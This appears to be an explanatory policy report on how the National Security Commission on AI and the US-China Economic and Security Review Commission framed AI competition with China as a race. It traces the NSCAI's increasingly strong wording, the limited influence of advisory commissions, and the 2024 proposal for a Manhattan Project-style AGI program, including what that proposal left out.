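# How two US commissions framed AI competition with China as a decisive race

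## What are the two commissions, and what power do they have?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI commission) was a temporary body that advised the US president and Congress on artificial intelligence (AI) and defense from 2019 until October 2021. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission) is a standing body that reports to Congress every year on economic ties with China and what they mean for US security. Both have described AI as a contest between the two countries. The AI commission argued in its final report of March 2021 that the United States had to win. In November 2024, the China commission asked Congress for a program to acquire artificial general intelligence, modeled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the atomic bomb.

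Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Whether it makes sense to race for it depends largely on what the winner would get. A first-mover advantage is any benefit from being first, and rivals can often erode it. For example, an army that gets AI to sort its satellite photographs two years before its rival does will see more until the rival catches up. In a decisive race, the winner gains an advantage that the loser cannot overcome. That might happen if the leader's AI improved itself faster than anyone else could match, or let its owner shut down rival projects. People who talk about an "AI race" often don't say which kind they mean, even though a country that believed in a decisive race would have reason to accept far greater sacrifices and risks to win it.

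### Advice that binds nobody

Congress often sets up advisory commissions. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's in-house research office, lists 174 since 1989 in *Congressional Commissions* (2026), on subjects from motor fuel taxes to the September 11 attacks. Members of Congress, usually the party leaders, choose some or all of the commissioners, who tend to be subject experts or current and former officials.

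Legislators may hand a subject to a commission because they and their staff don't know enough about it, or because it falls under several committees, as AI does. A panel with members from both parties can make a proposal easier to accept, and famous members bring press attention. Critics say a commission also lets legislators look active on a controversial subject without taking a position, because they can share the credit if the report is well received and blame the commission if it isn't.

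The commissions' recommendations are only advice, and Congress does not have to act on them or even reply. Congress can give a commission more power, as it has for military base closures. Five times between 1988 and 2005, it authorized a panel to draw up a list of bases to close. Once the president had approved the list, it took effect unless Congress passed a resolution rejecting the entire list. Congress did not give that kind of power to the AI commission or the China commission.

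### The AI commission

Section 1051 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2019 established the AI commission. The NDAA is the yearly US defense law, and legislators attach other proposals to it because Congress passes one every year. Under the Senate bill for the commission, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint one of the 15 members and the Secretary of Defense two, with committee leaders in Congress also making appointments. The enacted law kept to that pattern, and committee leaders filled twelve of the seats. Inside Defense, a trade news service, reported that the Pentagon had two picks and that the deadline for appointments was November 13, 2018. None of the commissioners was a sitting member of Congress; they came from technology companies, universities and national security.

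Congress also told the commission what to study. According to the preface of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the topics in Section 1051 included national competitiveness, ways to keep a technological advantage, and international trends in cooperation and competitiveness. They also included research funding, the workforce, the risks of military use, ethics and data standards. The idea of AI as a competition between nations therefore came partly from Congress, but nothing in the list required the commissioners to conclude that the competition must have a winner.

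The commission had a modest budget of $10 million and a tight first timetable. C4ISRNET's *Is $10 million and 22 months enough to shape the future* (2019) reported that the law called for one report by February 2019 and more in August of 2019 and 2020, with the work ending by October 2020. The commissioners did not start until the spring of 2019. Their initial report, on July 31, mostly outlined later ones, and the vice chair, Robert Work, told reporters there was "not a lot of substance" in it, according to C4ISRNET's *National security commission will offer big AI report in 2021* (2019). The U.S. House of Representatives' draft of the next defense act, *H.R. 2500* (2019), included a section extending the commission.

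The commission issued interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, along with quarterly memorandums and some papers on COVID-19. It published its final report by consensus in March 2021 and closed on October 1, 2021. It did part of this work in public, though not entirely by choice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued for access to its records and meetings, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that the commission was subject to the law on open advisory committees. By the time of the final report, it had held five public plenary sessions totaling about 15 hours.

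### The China commission

Congress created the China commission in October 2000 and placed it in the legislative branch. Its mandate is to monitor and investigate the national security implications of US trade and economic relations with China, and to recommend laws and administrative action where it sees fit. Because its job is to look for security dangers, its reports are likely to contain many of them. It has twelve members on two-year terms. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader each choose three.

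The commissioners hold hearings and publish staff and contracted research year-round, and release their annual report late in the year. They also publish their recommendations to Congress as a separate list and mark the ones they think most important. AI is one of many subjects in these reports. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), which contains the AGI proposal, has ten chapters, only one of them on emerging technologies. Others cover consumer goods, the Middle East and Hong Kong. The latest report, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), came out on November 18, 2026. It also has ten chapters, one of them on China's AI industry from chips to models.

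The AI commission addressed its reports to both the president and Congress, while the China commission addresses its reports to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that others may be less likely to act on a report that goes to only one recipient. But the China commission is permanent, so if Congress ignores a proposal, the commissioners can make it again the next year. The AI commission had until October 2021 to get its ideas into law. After that, its members could only argue for them as private citizens or through other organizations.

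### From a report to a law

A commission can draft the legal text that legislators would need to turn its proposals into a bill. In March 2020, the AI commission attached an appendix of such text to NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020). By the start of July, Representative Elise Stefanik was offering a "package of recommendations" from the commission for the next NDAA, according to an amendment log from the U.S. House of Representatives (2020). Defense Daily's *AI Commission Urges Congress To Retain Key Recommendations* reported that the commission then lobbied to keep its provisions in the final defense bill. Congress adopted a number of the commission's proposals in the NDAA for fiscal 2021.

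The commission did the same with its final report, which came with draft laws and draft executive orders. Its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, said the commission would spend the next six months working with the White House, Congress and the Pentagon to carry out the main proposals, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

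Commissions can also influence policy through hearings and through their staff. *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort* is the record of a hearing that a House Armed Services subcommittee held in 2020, before the commission had finished its work. Agencies often lend people to commissions, and those people later return to their agencies or take other government jobs, where they may be able to act on what they helped write.

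### How often governments take the advice

Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, tested the common view in Washington that commission reports are ignored. In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, he assembled data on all 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He measured their influence by checking whether the government had adopted each panel's main proposals, at least in part, within two years, and by asking participants and officials to rate its effect on policy from one to five. The median rating was 2.95, with the 9/11 Commission highest at 4.61 and a 1992 panel on women in the armed forces lowest at 1.33, according to *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16* (Holsti, Dahl and colleagues, 2012), a set of reviews with a reply from Tama.

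A crisis made the biggest difference. Tama distinguishes commissions that follow a disaster or scandal from "agenda commissions", which Congress or the executive branch sets up in quiet times to advance a goal. *Recipe for Success* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, gives his adoption figures. Commissions that the executive branch creates in response to a crisis are the most successful, with about half of their recommendations implemented on average. For commissions formed without a crisis, around 31 percent are fully adopted. Tama also found that executive branch panels do better than congressional ones, partly because Congress is slow to appoint people, and that panels with narrow mandates do better than those with broad ones.

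The AI commission had all of these handicaps. Congress created it, no disaster had prompted it, and its subject was nearly everything about AI and national security. By Tama's figures, getting a third of its proposals adopted would have been a normal result. His study covers only temporary panels, which excludes the China commission, so the 31 percent is no guide to how that commission should do.

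The numbers have problems. Loch Johnson, a reviewer who had worked for one of the commissions in the sample, points out that some of the impact scores rest on as few as two interviews, with a median of six. One terrorism commission scored above the median even though the government had adopted none of its main proposals a year and a half later. Adoption is also easier to achieve than implementation. Amy Zegart judged intelligence commissions of the 1990s by implementation and found little effect. Tama replies that this test is unfair because a commission has usually disbanded by the time agencies carry out a reform.

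It is harder to show that a commission caused a law than to show that its recommendation was adopted, because the law might have passed anyway. Tama acknowledges that most commission recommendations have already been proposed by someone else, and that a unanimous bipartisan panel often adds political cover. In some cases, he has stronger evidence of a commission's influence. After a 2005 commission on prewar intelligence about Iraq, President George W. Bush reorganized parts of the FBI and the Justice Department over the objections of senior officials there, and an administration official told Tama, "It only happened because of the report."

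Sometimes a commission's report has little effect until a crisis occurs. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) describes a commission led by former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman that warned in January 2001 of a direct attack on American soil. The press and the new administration largely ignored the warning. After September 11, Senator Joseph Lieberman called Hart and Rudman to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, and the Department of Homeland Security was created in November 2002.

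A well-organized commission can also do better than the average without a crisis. The defense act that created the AI commission also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had a broad subject too. According to FDD, the government had implemented 58 percent of the cyber commission's 82 recommendations at least in part within two years of its report. That figure is generous because it includes partial successes, which the 31 percent does not, and because it comes from FDD, which houses the project that continues the commission's work and publishes the yearly assessments of its record. Still, FDD's explanation of the success is plausible. Staff turned 54 of the recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft law, and four sitting members of Congress served as commissioners and pushed the text through their own committees. The AI commission also drafted laws, but its supporters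 in Congress had to come from outside the commission.

Tama found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, however many it makes. In press coverage, one striking proposal can come to represent the whole report, whether or not it is enacted.

### Language, measures and belief

Counting enacted proposals misses some of a commission's influence. A commission may also supply a frame, which is a way of describing a problem that defines the danger, who is responsible and what should be done. If sales of advanced chips to China are a trade question, the danger is lost revenue, and the obvious remedy is to sell more. If they are part of an AI race, the danger is a Chinese lead, the federal government is responsible for preventing it, and the remedy is export controls, which forbid the sale of listed technology abroad or require a license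 for it.

An official can adopt the language of a race without acting much differently. For example, a senator might open a hearing on farm drones by saying that America is in an AI race with China, then vote on the bill as she would have anyway.

Officials can also adopt a commission's measures without adopting its framing of AI as a race. For example, the Commerce Department could tighten export controls on a type of chip along the lines a commission proposed, but only because its staff want to keep the chip out of missile programs.

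Believing that the stakes are decisive is a separate kind of adoption. For example, an adviser might write in a private memo that the United States will never recover if China reaches AGI six months ahead, and therefore urge the president to skip four months of safety tests. This kind of adoption is the hardest for an outsider to detect, because speeches about irreversible defeat are easy to make and can serve other purposes, such as winning a budget fight. A sacrifice that only makes sense to someone who thinks the loser cannot catch up would be better evidence.

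## How did the AI commission present AI as a contest America had to win?

The AI commission approved its final report by a unanimous vote on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The executive summary makes the case for winning in a few pages. Without its recommendations, the argument goes like this:

1. AI gives an advantage in every field, civilian and military.
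2. American technological predominance is under threat for the first time since the Second World War.
3. China could become the world's leader in AI within a decade.
4. Advances in AI build on themselves, and moving first brings significant advantages.
5. The United States must therefore act now, and win.

The commissioners gave reasons for some of these steps and simply asserted others.

### An advantage in every field

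In the executive summary, NSCAI borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity and called AI "a field of fields". It meant that people can build AI into almost anything, unlike a single breakthrough such as a stealth bomber. It argued that a machine that perceives, evaluates and acts faster and more accurately than a person will help any owner, whether a retailer or an air force. NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) gives examples from farming to drug discovery. As proof that autonomous weapons are spreading, it cites the fighting of October 2020, when Azerbaijan used Turkish drones and Israeli loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) against Armenia.

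In the same draft, the commissioners warned that employing AI is "a slog even after the science is settled". Someone has to prepare the data, adapt the software to old equipment and overcome resistance inside the organization. They expected many of the most important effects to come from existing algorithms, some more than a decade old. On that view, a country could lead the world in AI research and still fall behind in using it, which they feared was happening in the US government.

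The commission's military argument is mostly about speed. It says AI will shrink the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, and human operators cannot fend off drone swarms or automated cyberattacks at that pace, so a country that tries to defend itself without AI is inviting disaster. This is a good reason for the United States to have AI but a weaker reason to have it first, because a defender whose systems are about as good as the attacker's may do well enough. The executive summary doesn't distinguish between needing AI and needing it first.

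### A lead under threat

The executive summary gives no evidence for the claim about the Second World War, and another part of the report undercuts it. The commissioners wanted Congress to pass a second National Defense Education Act. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* quotes their explanation that Congress passed the first one out of fear that America had fallen behind after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. Either America's lead had already been under threat between the war and 2021, or Washington had wrongly panicked about losing it.

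The most concrete evidence of American weakness concerns hardware. In the report's opening letter, *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work pointed out that a single plant, 110 miles across the water from China, made the vast majority of the world's most advanced chips. They thought it might take $35 billion of federal money to revive production in the United States. A blockade or a war could cut off the supply and leave the country short of chips whether or not it had better AI than China, so the argument for building chip plants does not depend on a race.

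### China within a decade

The commissioners gave the most evidence for their claim about China. NSCAI's *Interim Report* (2019) cites a thirtyfold increase in China's overall research funding between 1991 and 2015. It also cites a study's forecast that Chinese researchers would overtake Americans in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and the most-cited 1 percent by 2025. China's government had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and had picked a "national team" of companies, including Baidu and Alibaba, to help.

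The interim report also lists American strengths. Three-quarters of the world's top 100 AI startups were American. About 80 percent of the foreign students who earned computer science doctorates in the United States stayed afterwards, including those from China. Counting each country's allies made the American advantage even larger.

By 2021 the commissioners were stating the forecast more strongly in some places than in others. The most careful version is in Chapter 9. *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation*, NSCAI's own summary of that chapter, says that the leading indexes generally put the United States ahead, but that the gap was closing quickly and China stood "a reasonable chance" of overtaking in the coming decade. The executive summary describes China's capacity rather than its chances, saying it has the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead if trends do not change.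 In their letter, Schmidt and Work called China a peer in many areas of AI and already a leader in some applications. These statements don't contradict each other, but the letter alone makes the American lead seem closer to gone than Chapter 9 does. The commissioners had reason to make the forecast in 2021, whether or not it came true.

### The benefits of being first

The claim about first-mover advantages most needs an argument, because it turns a rivalry into a race. The executive summary states the claim in half a sentence, introduced by "We know", without supporting it.

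The closest thing to support for this claim is a passage about online platforms in NSCAI's January draft. A company with more users collects more data, which it uses to train better algorithms. These improve its product, which attracts more users. Eventually a few companies become entrenched. If those companies are Chinese, the draft argued, the Chinese government could harvest data from users abroad and would have more power to coerce other countries and spread propaganda there.

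This mechanism is real and may explain why search engines and social networks are hard to displace, but it applies to consumer platforms. An army does not get better targeting software by attracting more customers. The commissioners had themselves written in the 2019 interim report that the advantages of a large data pool "may be overstated", because better algorithms and synthetic data would make the quantity matter less. They added that data is useful only for particular purposes. China's data gave it an unsurpassed understanding of Chinese shoppers, but perhaps no wider advantage.

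Advances in AI can also build on themselves without favoring the leader. Schmidt and Work described AI as "often open-source, and diffusing rapidly". If that is right, the follower can build on the same advances as the leader.

The claim also fits poorly with the forecast about China. The commission said the United States was ahead and China was catching up fast, but if being ahead brought large and self-reinforcing advantages, the gap should have been growing. The commissioners could reply that a more determined government, like China's, can overcome a rival's head start, but then the United States could also recover if it fell behind. They could instead reply that the advantages begin only once AI is in wide use. That might be right, but the executive summary contains no argument for it.

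Many of the commission's proposals do not depend on this claim. It called for doubling federal funding for non-defense AI research every year until spending reached $32 billion in 2026, training more engineers, and staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips. AI's usefulness and China's growing capability are reason enough to consider most of these measures, but they do not, on their own, justify the insistence on winning.

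### How the commissioners made it vivid

Schmidt and Work began their letter with former secretary of state Henry Kissinger's dilemma: leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least, and by the time they know more, it is often too late. They added that America's freedom to act was shrinking. By this reasoning, not knowing much about AI is a reason to hurry. The reasoning would equally support early action against almost any uncertain danger, including the danger of building unsafe AI too quickly.

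The letter ends by paraphrasing Winston Churchill, saying that the country was at "the beginning of the beginning" of the competition. Churchill had spoken of "the end of the beginning" in November 1942, after the British victory at El Alamein, so the allusion evokes a world war. The phrase "window of vulnerability", in the executive summary, recalls the Cold War. Around 1980, American hawks used it for the years in which they thought Soviet missiles could destroy American ones in their silos.

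The letter cites President Dwight Eisenhower for his spending. In 1956, as a fiscally conservative Republican working with a Democratic Congress, he committed $10 billion to the interstate highways, or $96 billion in 2021 money. The chair and vice chair wanted $40 billion for AI research and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending in the coming years. They said this was no time for "abstract criticism of industrial policy" or fear of deficits. The highways are a sensible precedent for large public investment but not for a race, because the United States wasn't competing with the Soviet Union to build them first.

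The report also sets a 2025 deadline for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready". For the military, this meant shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understood the technology, faster purchasing, and new ways of fighting. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021) put the date in its opening sentence. The executive summary does not base the deadline on any estimate of when China would be ready. It describes a possible Chinese lead in the next decade.

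Values were a substantive part of the argument. Schmidt and Work called China's domestic use of AI surveillance "a chilling precedent" for anyone who cherishes individual liberty. In Chapter 9, the commissioners went through China's research papers, startups and social media companies, then wrote that none of it would worry them from a national security perspective if China were not led by an authoritarian regime that threatens American interests. But the draft notes that more than half of the world's advanced democracies also use AI surveillance, and Schmidt and Work worried that technology was fueling extremism in the United States.

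### Cooperation inside a plan to win

The commissioners wrote in the opening lines of the executive summary that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon". They had explained why in the January draft. The Soviet and American space programs did their research separately and traded little with each other. American and Chinese AI researchers work on joint projects, their companies share supply chains, and many Chinese scientists study and work in the United States.

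The moon race also had a finish line, and everyone could see who had crossed it. AI, as a field of fields, has no such line. But the commission rejected the comparison in a sentence about "the race for AI supremacy," so it still presented AI as a race.

The commissioners opposed cutting all ties with China because the two countries were so entangled. They wrote that a full break would hurt Americans and that much of the contact benefited both countries. They recommended "targeted disentanglement", which meant separating from China in a few key sectors to protect critical industries and limit illicit technology transfer, while research and trade continued elsewhere. They also wanted stricter export controls on chipmaking equipment and tighter vetting of some visa applicants, so the remaining cooperation would have continued under more suspicion.

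NSCAI proposed a regular, high-level dialogue between the United States and China on science and technology. Officials would look for joint projects, for example on climate change or disaster relief, and raise objections to particular uses of technology while building working relationships. The commission even listed principles for continued cooperation with competitors as one of two prerequisites for winning, alongside White House leadership.

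The commissioners wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China. They also wanted forums where rivals could discuss how AI might make a crisis more dangerous, and international standards for testing autonomous weapons. They rejected a global ban on such weapons as neither feasible nor in the American interest at the time. These modest arms-control proposals rest on the assumption that China's government will be around to bargain with and that some of its interests overlap with America's.

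The commissioners said they did not want the United States to imitate China by adopting a state-directed economy, a five-year plan or "military-civil fusion", the Chinese policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Schmidt and Work wrote in their letter that countries should "race together" toward benefits for humanity such as vaccines, but added in the next sentence that "we must win" the AI competition that was intensifying the rivalry with China.

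### How the wording changed

The commission's language became stronger over the course of its published drafts. The table compares the November 2019 interim report, the introduction to the January 2021 draft, and the March 2021 executive summary.

| Subject | November 2019 | January 2021 | March 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What AI resembles | "really a general purpose technology" | "a very different kind of general purpose technology" | "not even comparable to a general-purpose technology like electricity" |
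| America's position | "a moment of strategic risk" | "a moment of strategic vulnerability" | a "window of vulnerability the United States has already entered" |
| Who gains | Falling behind "could endanger U.S. national security" | "whoever translates AI developments into applications first will have the advantage" | advances "build on themselves and confer significant first-mover advantages" |

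In 2019 the commissioners compared themselves to Americans of the late nineteenth century wondering how electricity would affect war and society. By March 2021 they considered the comparison inadequate, though they still quoted Edison's remark about electricity.

The change in the last row matters most. The January and March texts end with almost the same paragraph, and several sentences are identical. The January sentence about who gains is nearly a truism, since a country that adopts a useful tool first will benefit from it first. The March replacement adds that an early lead grows. The March text also names China as the country determined to surpass America, where the January text referred only to a "competitor".

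The claim about the Second World War was also added late and does not appear in the draft's introduction. There, "for the first time" refers to the possibility that the best scientists were staying home or going to countries other than the United States.

NSCAI's stated goal had begun to change before the 2021 report. Its 2019 interim report is about what the United States must do to "preserve U.S. advantages", but by March 2020 the commission was writing of efforts to "win the AI competition". The structure of its reports changed later. The 2019 report organized its work under five headings, the last of which was to marshal global AI cooperation, and the *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* of October 2020 still had five sections along those lines. The 2021 report has two parts, the second called "Winning the Technology Competition".

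The 2019 interim report already opened with the return of great power competition and a threat to American military superiority. Chapter 9 of the final report repeats, almost unchanged, a 2019 sentence about the country with the strongest economic base being best placed to "seize the mantle of world leadership". The commissioners also continued to oppose a complete break with China, having written in 2019 that the choice between cooperating and disentangling need not be a binary one.

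### First reactions

National security analysts liked the interim report. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found "a lot to like" in it and praised it for clearly recognizing that the country was in a strategic competition (CNAS 2019). CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, called the report's recommendations "deservedly bold" and endorsed its emphasis on diplomacy.

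Others took it as a sign of where American policy was going. Red Analysis' *U.S. National Security Commission for Artificial Intelligence Interim report* (2019), by the political scientist Helene Lavoix, described it as the return of realpolitik and cited Kissinger's presence at the launch conference as another signal. Lavoix also noted that the commissioners had called China a challenge, not a threat. News coverage was less careful about such distinctions. Gizmodo reported that the panel feared America was falling too far behind in "the AI arms race", though the commissioners' own phrase was "strategic competition".

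The most useful early criticism came in September 2020, in time for the commission to respond. Three groups that study AI risk, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, jointly submitted *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They accepted that the United States should keep its commercial and military edge, but argued that great power competition could not be the sole focus because pandemics, climate change and failures in complex systems also threaten Americans.

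The groups also explained how racing could make the country less safe. A country can count a rival's tanks more easily than it can judge the rival's AI, so each side may assume the worst and build more. Automated weapons could react to one another faster than people can intervene and start a "flash war" that nobody intended. Officials afraid of falling behind might also deploy systems before they are safe. The groups wanted an executive order on autonomous weapons that would have the State Department study the effects of international regulation, possibly including a ban.

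Parts of the final report are consistent with this advice. The executive summary includes pandemics and climate change among the reasons to rethink national security, and the proposals on nuclear weapons and crisis stability address the danger of unintended war. The groups' advice may not be the reason, since the commission had already published papers on COVID-19 and, in 2019, had raised the risk of accidents. The commissioners did not ask whether their own call to win would make these dangers worse.

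CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) welcomed the final report the day it came out as "the opening salvo" of a national technology strategy and expected it to shape policy, especially in the Pentagon. Journalists emphasized different parts of the report. VentureBeat covered its warning that the United States could lose its military technical superiority within a decade and its proposal for dialogue with Beijing. Jodi Xu Klein's South China Morning Post article, *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*, led with the advice to compete head-on without completely decoupling.

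The harshest response, in The Nation, compared the report to Cold War warnings about bomber and missile "gaps", with China in place of the Soviet Union, and accused the commissioners of wanting America to become more like China in order to beat it. It predicted that universities would become outposts of the Defense Department and that Washington would shut down academic exchanges with China. These predictions went well beyond the commissioners' proposals, and the article acknowledged that the commissioners opposed cutting all scientific links. It had better grounds for doubting that anyone could apply the stricter vetting without discriminating against Chinese scholars. It also urged Congress to ask whether AI would really decide future battles, which the report mostly assumes.

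### What would losing have meant?

The final report frames AI as a race, with a rival, a deadline and a demand for victory. But the commissioners did not claim that the race would be decisive, in the sense that the loser could never recover. They described the advantages as "significant" and did not suggest they were permanent. In 2019 they had warned that if America lost its lead in AI technology, its soldiers and spies would have to use inferior systems, "or buy better ones from China or elsewhere". That would be humiliating and dangerous, but a country in that position could still catch up.

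Their remedies also suit a long contest. They wanted to improve science teaching from kindergarten onwards, found an academy for government technologists and rebuild the chip industry. A child who started kindergarten in 2021 would not finish college until the late 2030s, so better kindergarten teaching would be of little help in a contest settled for good within ten years. On safety, the January draft quotes the basketball coach John Wooden's motto, "be quick, but don't hurry", and warns that hurrying could be dangerous if it made the public lose confidence in AI. People who believed that second place meant permanent defeat would probably have accepted more risk.

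Some passages do lean toward a decisive race. The platform argument ends with a few companies entrenched, Kissinger's dilemma ends with the chance to act gone, and the phrase "win the AI era" suggests that one country could dominate the whole period. The commissioners never defined victory, so a reader of the 2021 report could supply a definition, including one in which the loser never recovers. They set some measurable goals, such as the two-generation lead in chips, but reaching them would not end the competition. In a study for the Middle East Institute, Carchidi and Soliman (2024) complained that the United States still had no explicit conception of "AI supremacy", and that this threatened its long-term strategy.

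A first-mover advantage would most likely become decisive through AGI, but the commissioners paid it little attention. In 2019 they noted that experts disagreed about when it might arrive and chose to focus on "narrow" AI, systems built for particular tasks. The January 2021 draft has one paragraph on it. The commissioners wrote that more general AI would have an enormous economic, social and security impact, but that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They still thought the United States should work toward it as a long-term goal.

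In the final report, NSCAI's *Artificial Intelligence in Context* includes a short section on more general AI as one of the frontiers of research. It also admits that forecasting is difficult, since few people five years earlier would have predicted programs that could write almost like a human. The executive summary does not mention AGI. The commissioners wanted America to win a contest over the kinds of AI that many countries could already see and copy. They had written in the interim report that AI was "not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project".

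## How did the China commission come to propose a Manhattan Project for AGI?

In 2019, the AI commission said that AI development was unlike the Manhattan Project. The China commission released an annual report on November 19, 2024. Its first recommendation was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

The proposal, about 130 words long, is the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report. After defining AGI, the commissioners asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with money for leading AI, cloud and data center companies "and others". They also wanted the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a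 "DX rating", the top priority in the government's system for ranking defense orders.

### What the two measures would do

Congress usually funds programs one year at a time, so a company that builds a data center for a government customer can't be sure of being paid in later years. Multiyear authority lets an agency sign a contract for several years at once, as the Pentagon does for some ships and aircraft. The company can then borrow against the contract and build sooner. Congress has less freedom to change its mind, though, because canceling such a contract usually costs money.

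Under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, an American company that receives a rated order generally has to accept it and, if it can't meet all its deadlines, fill it before unrated orders. Most rated orders carry a DO rating, and DX orders go ahead of those too. If a factory building power transformers for a hospital and a housing development received a DX order for an AGI data center and couldn't finish everything on time, it would have to fill the data center's order first. It would also have to put the DX rating on its own orders for steel and copper, so the priority would pass down the supply chain.

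The rating works best when few orders have it, and the Pentagon has kept the DX list short, mostly for programs such as nuclear missiles. No DX order automatically takes priority over another. The "artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, cooling equipment, generators and cable, and if all of these had top priority, a missile program might have to compete with a data center for the same parts. The rating also has little force abroad, since the US government can't order a factory in Taiwan to put American customers first. The commissioners wrote that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the advanced chips that the American companies Nvidia and AMD design.

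### What the commissioners left out

The commissioners did not say how much the program would cost, which agency would run it or when it should succeed. They also did not say whether the government or the companies would own the finished system, or how to keep rivals from stealing it. They proposed no tests or other measures for safety. They did not name China in the proposal, although "racing" implies a rival.

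The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is more specific elsewhere than in its AGI proposal. Its executive summary lists the ten recommendations the commission considered most important, the fourth of which concerns export controls. That recommendation would give the Commerce Department 30 days to tell congressional committees about certain licenses. It would also create a task force with its own budget, reporting to the national security advisor, with members from five named departments and the intelligence agencies. A congressional aide could start drafting a bill from these details, but would have to design the AGI program before drafting a bill for it.

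The definition of AGI is also confusing because it combines two different standards. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that could do the work of a competent lawyer, chemist or translator, but not of the best ones, might meet the first standard but would fail the second. The second is close to what researchers call superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly everything. Some early coverage, including by the government technology news site MeriTalk, quotes the definition with "usurp" in place of "surpass".

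It's also unclear when the program would end. The country could finish "acquiring" AGI, but the commissioners wanted contracts large enough to serve "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", and staying the leader would require more spending for as long as anyone else was competing.

### The hearing in February

The technology chapter draws partly on a hearing that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission held on February 1, 2024. The transcript, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), records testimony from nine witnesses on Chinese information technology in the United States, the Chinese military's use of AI and quantum technology, and commercial fields such as biotechnology and batteries. The witnesses came from think tanks, a law firm, another federal commission, a cybersecurity company and a defense software company,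 and none came from a company building the most advanced AI models.

Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the hearing with Michael Wessel, came closest to the later proposal. He called AI "a factory for intelligence" and described it as a system that could solve any puzzle. He also argued that China, with four times as many people as the United States, could have an economy four times as large if it merely matched American productivity. He said that "parity means the West is losing" and that the United States should aim for technological dominance.

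Helberg's arithmetic calls for a permanent lead, because Americans would have to stay more productive than the Chinese for as long as China had more people. Inventing AGI first would secure that lead only if China could not soon build or copy AGI itself.

Neither co-chair mentioned AGI in his opening statement, and no commissioner raised it in the first round of questions to the panel on military AI. The commissioners asked about Ukraine's use of AI to find targets, TikTok's data on Americans, labels for AI-generated content, and the refrigerators and lasers used in quantum computers.

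Jacob Stokes, a witness from CNAS, recommended in the same round that the United States improve its own military AI, slow the most dangerous Chinese uses, and shape international rules, in some cases together with China. He and Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, of the research organization RAND, favored talks with Beijing. Stokes had low expectations for the talks and thought an agreement with verification, like those on nuclear arms, might be decades away. Commissioner Randall Schriver was more doubtful, pointing out that China's government still claimed its 2023 spy balloon was a weather balloon.

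### How the idea entered the report

Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, suggested the AGI program. In February 2025, he told Axios what he had said to his fellow commissioners "when I put this idea on the table". The transcript of the technology hearing lists seven commissioners without Kuiken, but by November 2024 there were twelve, including him. So he seems to have joined after the hearing, and he probably made his suggestion before mid-October, since the report is current as of October 11.

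All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole, which also covers Taiwan, toy safety and import duties. Their letter to Congress mentions no separate vote on AGI. A commissioner who doubted the AGI proposal could have voted yes for the sake of the other 31 recommendations. However, the commissioners also agreed on which ten recommendations mattered most, and they listed the AGI proposal first. The order seems deliberate, since the biotechnology proposals from the same chapter come fifth.

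The rest of the report does little to support the proposal. In nearly 800 pages, AGI comes up only in the recommendation, which has no endnotes. The AI part of the technology chapter, about 26 pages long, covers chips, cloud computing, language models, data, military contracts and robots, but not whether anyone could build AGI, when it might arrive or what a country could do with it. AI appears once in the introduction to the executive summary, in a list of industries that China wants to dominate.

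The chapter's other recommendations have no endnotes either, but it's easier to see where they came from. The commissioners wanted Congress to restrict or ban imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots, and the chapter has about two pages on such robots and their possible military uses. They also wanted to require government approval for Chinese involvement in American biotechnology, and the chapter describes how the Chinese companies BGI and WuXi had become part of American genetics and drug supply chains.

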